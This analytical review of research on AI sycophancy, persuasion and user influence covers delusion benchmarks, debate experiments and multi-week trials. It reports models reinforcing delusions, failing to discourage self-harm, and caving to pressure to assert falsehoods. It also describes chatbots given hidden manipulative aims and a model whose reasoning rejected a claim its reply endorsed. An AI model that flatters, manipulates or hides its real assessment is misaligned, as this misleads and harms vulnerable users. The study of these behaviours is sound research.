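An assistant's stored notes about a user can influence its answers more than the full conversation would. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) invented conversations in which a user voiced a misconception or a dubious moral rule. They then asked the model a related question that it had answered correctly with no history, and counted how often it switched to the wrong answer that fit the user's view.

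On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 1.0% of the time when asked again without any history, which gives an idea of the chance variation. It switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, a widely used memory system. Answers to the science questions switched much less often, at most 4% of the time with any memory system.

The researchers mainly blame the step that turns a conversation into notes, which tends to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. They tested this by changing the assistant in the invented conversations from supportive to critical. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, a system whose notes seem to keep more of the assistant's side, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism and took the claim back, Mem0's rate fell to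 6.9%.

Accurate notes had just as strong an effect. When the user's stored view was right, the model corrected between 72% and 87% of the moral answers it had initially got wrong. A large effect of history therefore doesn't prove sycophancy. To avoid this problem, *PersistBench* (2026) tests for sycophancy only on questions whose answers should not depend on the user's beliefs, which excludes cases like the underwater camera.

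A conversation history also contains the assistant's earlier replies, so the comparison can credit the user with influence that came from a model. The problem is acute in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. At each user message, a newer model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers scored the reply, then returned to the original transcript for the next message.

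Longer histories made the replies worse. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Even after they adjusted for how often the earlier assistant had behaved in the same way, another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points. But a replay cannot show whether a newer model would have steered the conversation elsewhere much earlier.

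### Simulated users who keep pushing

A simulated user can react to what the model says. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 structured 12-turn scenarios in which a delusion develops step by step. In Spiral-Bench, which the researcher Sam Paech released in 2025, the open-source model Kimi K2 improvises the part of a trusting and easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 scores each reply on nine behaviours, including pushback, flattery and delusion reinforcement. At launch, The Decoder reported a score of over 86 for GPT-5 and 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek's R1.

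Such tests usually use the model's API, the connection meant for software developers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether the results hold on the ChatGPT website. They ran 14 of Spiral-Bench's openings on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the website, for 56 conversations in total. On the website, research assistants pasted in each of Kimi K2's messages by hand. Two assistants checked every reply for four helpful behaviours, such as referring the user to outside help, and four harmful ones, such as escalating the drama, and rated the strength of each one they found from 1 to 3.

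GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. Both models referred website users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the early turns and GPT-5 increasingly toward the end, when the simulated user had deteriorated further. The test date made an even bigger difference than the choice of API or website. GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API in August 2025, but by October the balance had reversed. The human graders agreed with each other only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviours), but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

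*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies pressure over more turns. A simulated user argues for a mistaken belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, for up to 25 turns. Each turn is a single sentence with a new argument, using one of 24 tactics chosen to suit the model's last reply. A judge scores how firmly the model still holds the correct position, from 4 down to 0. A score of 0, called collapse, means that the model has asserted the false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

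| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have improved its own score. Even so, a five-turn test would have missed much of the yielding. User influence can change what a model says while the correct answer remains in its reasoning. In models whose written reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective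 note, but the reply left the note out.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

SPINE instructs the simulated user never to concede. Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 rounds, so the last column for each kind of claim shows how a model responds to unusual stubbornness, not what a typical user would experience.

The choice of character also affects the ranking of models. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet, which did poorly with Spiral-Bench's seeker, did quite well with a different set of simulated users who had symptoms of psychosis. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) controlled for character by running the same simulated people twice, once distressed and once equally distressed but also delusional, so the difference in scores reflects the delusional framing. The delusion raised the score for confirming delusions by at most 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and Claude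 Haiku 4.5, but by about 1 for the two most vulnerable open models.

A deeper problem is that the models playing users were trained to be assistants. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated users write long, formal messages and cooperate until the task is done, whereas real users get frustrated and leave. The researchers had models read 735 real conversations turn by turn and predict when the user would quit. GPT 5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of the conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best performer, did so in 10.7%.

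They then tried to correct the bias by adjusting a small model's internal activity. They had the model reflect on the same conversations as the user and as the assistant, then subtracted its average activity as the assistant from its average activity as the user. Adding this difference back while the model played a user made its messages shorter and more casual, and made it more likely to quit. However, it was hardly better at quitting at the right moment, and at the strongest setting it often quit far too early. In simulated maths lessons, the adjustment also exaggerated the behaviour that the instructions asked for, by 17.9 percentage points compared with real students. The internal signal of the user role faded as conversations went on, so the correction may work less well in tests that last 20 or 25 turns. These experiments mostly involved people seeking help with tasks, so the size of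 the bias in a simulated delusional user is unknown.

Simulated users can behave oddly. In one conversation from the ChatGPT audit, after repeated advice to seek help, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at the hospital, all while continuing to chat. GPT-5 responded encouragingly. Such a transcript is evidence of how the assistant behaves, but not of how people do. When Spiral-Bench's seeker starts ranting about delusional beliefs, nobody's mind has changed, because the seeker is playing the suggestible character described in its instructions.

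## Experiments that measure both sides within one conversation

To find out who moved, an experiment needs real people and a record of both their positions and the model's. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, researchers put people and a chatbot on opposite sides of a question and rated both sides' positions before and after they argued. In the example of the car-free city centre, this would give all four scores, the user's and the model's at the start and at the end.

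### A debate with four ratings

The researchers gave each of 266 US adults one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants rated their agreement and wrote down their reasons. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three arms. In the control arm, people read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. In the standard arm, they debated GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. In the personalised arm, GPT-4o had the same instructions plus a profile of the user, including their age, job, a one-sentence self-description and the opinion they had just written. Everyone spent at least ten minutes on the task and then rated their agreement again.

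The model's starting position was the one in its instructions. To get its final position, the researchers gave GPT-4o the conversation and prompted it for a rating and a written argument, much like those the participants had provided. They collapsed the nine-point ratings into five points and calculated how far each side had moved, ignoring direction.

| Arm | Average change in users | Average change in the model |
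|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | 0 (fixed statement) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither group of chatbot users changed significantly more than the control group, but the gap between user and model fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points in the standard arm and from 3.54 to 1.65 in the personalised arm. The researchers concluded that users had barely changed and that most of the narrowing came from changes in the model.

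They also sorted the conversations into six patterns, according to what happened to the gap and who contributed more.

| Change in the gap | Who moved more | Standard | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Model | 44 | 45 |
| Closed | User | 22 | 14 |
| Closed | Both equally | 3 | 5 |
| The two swapped sides | User | 1 | 6 |
| The two swapped sides | Model | 1 | 0 |
| Stayed the same or widened | | 13 | 12 |

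The paper reports that the model closed the gap in 62% and 64% of conversations, but these percentages exclude the conversations in the last row. With those included, the shares are 52% and 55%. The user moved more in about a quarter of all conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that users barely moved.

### Why the direction of change matters

If one user goes from 2 to 3 and another from 3 to 2, the average absolute change is one point, though the average opinion has not changed. People who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers, and an absolute measure counts all of this variation as movement.

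Subtracting the control group's figure does not solve the problem. For example, half the people without a chatbot might drift up one point and half down one point, while everyone with a chatbot moves one point toward the model. The average absolute change is one point in both groups, so the chatbot appears to have had no effect, even though it moved everyone in the same direction.

The published averages suggest that something similar happened here. In the standard arm, the gap closed by 1.75 points, while the model moved by an average of 1.19. Even if all of the model's movement was toward the user, users must have closed the remaining 0.56 points by moving toward the model. By the same subtraction, users in the personalised arm closed at least about 0.4 points.

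In the control arm, where only the user could change position, the gap did not close. The paper estimates that the gap in the standard arm closed by 1.77 points relative to the control arm. It closed by 1.75 points in absolute terms, so the gap in the control arm must have widened by about 0.02. Changes of opinion therefore cancelled out in the control group but not among the chatbot users. The 0.56 points is 14% of the full range, since the ends of a five-point scale are four points apart. This is a minimum calculated from averages, without a margin of error, but it suggests a sizeable effect on users that the absolute measure did not show.

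A larger experiment shows how much absolute change can exaggerate movement. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (*The Hidden Puppet Master*, 2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments or making the user dependent on it. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

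Participants' ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, but most of this movement cancelled out. The standardised effect, which takes direction into account, was only about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly 3 points. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much ratings would have changed without one. The hidden aim did affect the direction of change. When the aim was harmful, people had about twice the odds of shifting toward the belief that served it.

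Shen and colleagues also applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion in text. Almost none of the scores predicted how far people's beliefs moved, and the best had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers conclude that detecting manipulation and predicting belief change are different tasks. They may be right, but they tested the detectors against absolute change, which includes random variation that no one can predict from a transcript. When they asked language models to predict the direction of the change as well as its size, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.46. Part of that improvement may be because the models were given each person's starting rating, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

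### What counts as movement by the model

The model's side of the debate experiment has different problems. The researchers always assigned GPT-4o the position opposite to the user's, so any drift away from it counted as movement toward the user. On average, the model moved closer to neutral without changing sides. The users' arguments could have caused this, but the instruction could also have weakened over a long conversation, or GPT-4o could have drifted back toward what it would normally say on the subject.

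The control arm cannot separate these explanations, because a fixed statement can't change. A better comparison would give the model the same instructions and a user who argues for neither side, then ask for the same final rating. The researchers also found that users' logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories each preceded a shift by the model about 40% of the time, so the kind of argument seems to have mattered little.

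The model also gave its final rating in response to a prompt that the user never saw. Human annotators checked which side a sample of the accompanying written arguments took. That check can show whether a rating matches its argument, but not whether the model had taken that position in the conversation.

According to the researchers, personalisation amplified the movement on both sides. However, the scores varied so widely that chance could account for the differences between the standard and personalised arms, for both users and the model. Chance could also explain why the user swapped sides with the model in six personalised conversations and only one standard one. The paper gives the number of people analysed as 259, but the reported arms of 83, 84 and 82 add up to 249. A discrepancy of ten people could hardly erase the model's shift of more than a point, but it could alter the much smaller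 differences between groups of users.

Users noticed some of the convergence. Afterwards, they rated on a nine-point scale how similar the AI's position had been to theirs at the start and at the end. The gap they perceived narrowed by 29% of the scale's range in the standard arm and 36% in the personalised arm. The measured figures were 44% and 47%. The comparison is rough because users rated similarity on one scale and agreement with a proposal on the other, and because they had to recall the AI's starting position.

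### Whether sycophancy persuades

Two recent sets of experiments appear to disagree about whether sycophancy changes people's minds.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be at fault, and participants then read a reply that either agreed with that judgment or took the poster's side.

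In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

| Difference between agreeing and disagreeing AI (seven-point scales) | Written dilemmas | Live chat |
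|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing model also trusted it 8% to 9% more than the others trusted theirs, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. Participants then wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis of these letters, 75% of people whose model had disagreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of people whose model had agreed.

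These results show that the two kinds of AI had different effects, but not which one changed people's views. The agreeing model may have made users more confident that they were right, or the disagreeing model may have made them less confident. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, and they note that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also rated their own conduct only after the conversation, so there is no baseline. As in case A, an agreeing model could have an effect just by keeping people from giving up an opinion.

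Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found no link between sycophancy and opinion change. They asked 616 people, recruited with quotas based on UK census data, to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to defend one side if tenable in two groups and assigned it no stance in a third. They did not instruct it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their views aloud without an AI, and their opinions before and after were almost the same (a correlation of 0.94).

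| Stance assigned to the model | Opinion shift compared with control | Sycophantic conversations | Conversations in which the model brought in new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87% | 98% |
| None | −0.37 | 98% | 73% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 87% | 88% |

GPT-4o moved people toward whichever side it defended, and even without an assigned stance it moved them toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough. It was less effective when it argued that feminism had gone too far, and it argued differently. It hedged in 89% of those conversations and changed the subject in 55%. When users disagreed with it, it engaged with their stated reasons 24.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% when it defended the other side. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o argues better for positions that match its own leanings, though good arguments for the "too far" side may be harder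 to find.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled a conversation sycophantic if the AI reinforced the user's opinion without seriously challenging it, including when it softened its objections until they had no force. Opinions shifted by about the same amount in sycophantic conversations as in the others (a difference of −0.05 points). But people in the sycophantic ones felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found the AI more persuasive. How persuasive people found the AI was therefore a poor measure of how much their opinions shifted.

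This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. Only around 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, so the margin of error is about half a point in either direction, larger than the shift from the model with no assigned stance. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random. An average could miss sycophancy that hardens opinions on both sides, as in Batista and Griffiths's model of biased sampling. Frantzi and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the effect depended on a person's initial opinion, and found no clear sign that it did.

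The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the researchers used the word "sycophancy" for different things. Cheng and colleagues varied the model's verdict on what the user had done. A verdict is a stance, and Frantzi and colleagues also found that the model's stance influenced people. An accommodating manner had no visible effect in the spoken conversations, where the model could be accommodating while arguing against the user's view. Cheng and colleagues tested something similar in their first experiment by making some replies warm and friendly and others neutral. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

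The topics differed as well. In a private quarrel, the AI has only the user's account, and the user may not have decided who was to blame. Opinions about feminism are usually much older, and the control group's answers hardly changed. People may therefore be easier to sway about a quarrel. An experiment could test this on both kinds of topic by independently varying which side the model takes and how accommodating it is.

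Both sets of experiments suggest that people like an assistant more when it agrees with them, which could matter if liking it brings them back for more conversations.

Frantzi and colleagues also measured movement on both sides of the spoken conversations by converting each turn into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating its distance from the opening turns. By this measure, users moved further than the model in every condition, whereas in the text debates the model appeared to move more. But this distance doesn't necessarily reflect a change of opinion, because a user who brings up a sister's job has moved away from the opening turns but may not have changed their mind about feminism.

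### How long the effect of one conversation lasts

All the ratings so far come from immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, followed up with some participants a month later. Their experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared change toward that position with a control group's, so random changes in opinion would cancel out.

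On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, or 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position. The 15.2-point figure is the better comparison for the debate experiment, where the model always opposed the user. It is close to the minimum of 14% of the scale implied by the standard arm.

Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.43 points. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered more. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the claims did not have to be true. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive,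 so the inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. They found that AI models were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders tested, including elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

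In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

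The effect seems to fade at an uneven rate, perhaps losing most of its strength early and the rest slowly. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The later experiments found about 14% remaining, and even the low end of their margin of error is far above 0.01%. But the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, so their results are not points on a single curve.

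These experiments also don't show what a second conversation would add. Suppose one conversation moves a person ten points, and four of those points remain a month later. If a second conversation adds another ten, the person is then 14 points from where they started. With monthly conversations and the same rate of loss, the total would level off at about 17. But if the second conversation only repeats the same arguments, it might just bring the person back to ten. The long-term effect depends on which of these happens.

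The political experiments also differ from regular use. Researchers chose the subject, told the model which side to take and paid people to take part. In regular use, people choose the subject and decide whether to come back, and the assistant may remember what they said last time. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the model that agreed with them, but only trials that follow people over time, such as those that exposed them to sycophantic AI for three weeks, can show what they do.

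## Randomised trials lasting days or weeks

A trial that runs for weeks can show effects that build up or wear off over repeated conversations. Researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of AI, or to no AI, and question them more than once. Every group lives through the same news events, and random assignment spreads job changes and break-ups roughly evenly between the groups. If the groups' answers diverge, the assigned difference in AI use is the likely cause.

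### What a comparison over time can identify

A trial comparing two chatbots would show no difference if both changed their users equally, as Holland's definition of a causal effect implies. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked for five minutes with either a chatbot playing a typical Republican or one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. Comparing these groups isolates the effect of the political conversation. The researchers would have needed a third group with no chatbot to measure the effect of chatting at all.

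A baseline measurement, taken before the exposure, shows which group changed. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

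In the second survey, the AI group was more likely than the human group to prefer an AI, but most of that gap came from a fall among people who had talked to a human. By the paper's counts, the share preferring an AI fell by 16.7 points in the human group, from 62.2% in the first survey, and rose by 2.4 points in the AI group, from 67.7%. These changes are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly between the surveys.

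If 25 of 100 participants would confide in an AI and 20 of the other 75 leave the study, the share who would confide rises from 25% to 31% through dropout alone. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only people who answered both surveys, but if one version of the AI causes more people to leave than another, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political arguments with a chatbot, 527 people completed the first session and 350 completed the second, and some groups lost more people than others.

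Finally, showing that a change lasts requires a follow-up after some time without the assistant.

### A month of daily ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human, so they could choose both. The table shows the results for the 981 people in the final analysis.

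| Assigned topics | Would choose AI: before, after | Change in points | Would choose a human: before, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6%, 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5%, 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1%, 81.6% | −1.5 |
| Everyone | 25.4%, 31.9% | +6.5 | 82.1%, 76.5% | −5.6 |

Subtracting one group's change from another's removes any effect of the month that was common to both. Compared with non-personal topics, personal topics raised people's preference for choosing AI by 12.8 points and lowered their preference for choosing humans by 8.8 points. Open-ended topics also produced a clear shift toward AI, but the extra decline in choosing humans could be due to chance.

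Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can compare conversation topics but not use with non-use. Growing public enthusiasm for AI could have contributed to the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9%. This is less likely because the non-personal group hardly changed over the same month. However, a month of non-personal conversation may have made that group less willing to confide in an AI, cancelling out a general rise.

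Open-ended use had almost as much effect as assigned personal use, even though a classifier labelled only 9.6% of the open-ended conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% of the personal ones. Occasional personal conversations may be enough to make people see an assistant as somebody to confide in.

The groups already differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a thousand. Exclusions may partly explain the gap. The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, after removing those who missed surveys, skipped daily tasks or wrote too little. People who disliked confiding in a machine could have abandoned the personal topics sooner than the non-personal ones.

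Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the personal group had three times the odds of choosing an AI. Random fluctuation can't easily explain the rise either, because an unusually high starting figure would tend to fall. But no adjustment can show how the missing people would have changed.

Randomised trials also measure behaviour that was not randomly assigned, and correlations with that behaviour don't establish which way influence flows. Participants whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, but people who already liked confiding in it may have prompted more validation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 981 people and found that the assigned conditions had no overall effect on psychosocial outcomes. People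 who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, which could be a result or a cause of the heavier use.

### Three weeks of sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of talking repeatedly to a sycophantic model. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each time choosing from a list of personal topics. Many of the topics involved questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

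GPT-4o tends to flatter without being told to, so the researchers made the neutral version by running each reply through the model a second time to remove validating language. They could then compare validation with its absence, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not do.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Dividing that difference by how much people vary gives a standardised effect of *d* = 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would have a smaller gap than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time.

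This result does not use the trial's no-AI group, which took only the first and last surveys and had no chatbot to rate every week. The first survey was about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly ones were about the participant's own chatbot. The 0.19 therefore shows that people were more inclined to consult a flattering assistant than a neutral one, but not how much either group had changed since before the trial. The difference also appeared early and persisted, so it is weak evidence of a gradual shift.

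Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though the chatbots kept no memory between conversations. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version.

People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20), but they spent about as much time with others. Feeling understood may explain the difference in satisfaction. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked this smaller gap to the lower satisfaction, but the researchers did not randomise the gap, so it may not be the cause.

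In the formal models of Chandra and colleagues and of Batista and Griffiths, repeated validation makes users increasingly certain. In this trial, people's certainty about their own perspectives stayed flat or declined slightly, and the sycophantic group was no more certain than the neutral one. The two groups did not differ in intellectual humility either (*d* = 0.01). This is some evidence against a general rise in confidence. It doesn't rule out a spiral of growing certainty about one particular belief, because participants moved between topics and the chatbot could not continue earlier conversations.

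In the AI groups, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 sessions, and in the no-AI group 10% did not complete both surveys. Participants received a bonus for finishing, so the trial can't show whether flattery keeps people coming back. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

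### Liking an assistant less while wanting it more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play after they stop enjoying it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether something similar happens with an AI that tries to befriend its users.

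They varied how relationship-seeking the AI was in the way a drug trial varies a dose. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an additional list, called a steering vector, on pairs of replies in which one was warm and personal and the other formal and detached. Adding the vector made the warm kind more likely, and subtracting it made the detached kind more likely. With *h* as the model's own numbers, *v* as the steering vector and *λ* as the dose, the change is

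*h<sub>new</sub> = h + λv*

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At high doses, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose increased. Sycophancy also rose on the researchers' tests, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so the trial cannot fully separate friendliness from flattery.

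The main trial involved 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered a survey, for a total of 3,534 participants.

Liking was measured by ratings after each conversation. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (positive doses) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions (negative doses). By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, a small drop of about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per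 conversation, which accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

The main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. This sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, so some of it may reflect participants being about to lose the assistant rather than growing attachment. This affects the comparison between versions less, because every group faced the same ending. On average, people with a warm version reported 6.0 points more sadness than people with a detached one.

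People who had used a warm version for a month also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after adjustment for their initial answers. Among people who had a single session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could be chance. The trial also measured behaviour. At the end, people could either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, but people had not been randomly assigned to the month-long or the single-session study. The warm and detached versions did not differ significantly on this measure.

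These averages can hide differences between individuals. When the researchers fitted a trend to each person's ratings, 23.0% liked the AI less over time but wanted it more, while 45.2% both liked and wanted it more. The method counted any downward trend, however slight, as a decline. Relationship-seeking AI led about one additional person in every 23 who used it to like it less but want it more, or one in every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics.

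Attachment and intentions to seek companionship peaked at a warmth dose of around 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28. A trial that compared only the extremes would have missed the peak, which lies closer to the assistants people were already using.

### Memory matters less than repeated use

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the AI memory mostly did not increase its influence, even though memory lets a model adapt to its user. Participants noticed whether the AI remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 with the feature and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI, or on their wellbeing. It made the AI seem more like a friend by only 3.0 points, compared with 14.5 points for relationship-seeking behaviour. Even without memory,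 people thought the warm versions were more personalised than the detached ones, so a friendly manner can make people feel known.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, mainly examined personalisation. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's had summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile based on a questionnaire. Dropout after the first session was 9.75% and did not differ significantly between groups.

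In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session (*d* = 0.19 per session) and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not clearly change any of these trends, and it did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a task where the AI proposed new uses for a household object.

After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation. Memory could not have caused this, because the memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on yet. The chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies are a likely explanation, and the result supports Jain and colleagues' suspicion that telling a model to personalise can have an effect on its own. Willingness to take advice later rose in every group.

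Personalisation also affected attitudes toward human advisers, but only when it came from the questionnaire. After five days, people without personalisation and people whose chatbot had memory had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile had not. They were significantly more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation, though the difference for friends could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine and is harder to mistake for a human adviser, but they did not test this.

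### Separating exposure from the passage of time

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes common to all groups to repeated exposure. But by the fifth session, participants had also answered the same questions four times and become used to the study. Each day also had its own topic. If the topics came in the same order for everyone, the effect of a more intimate topic on the last day would look like growing closeness.

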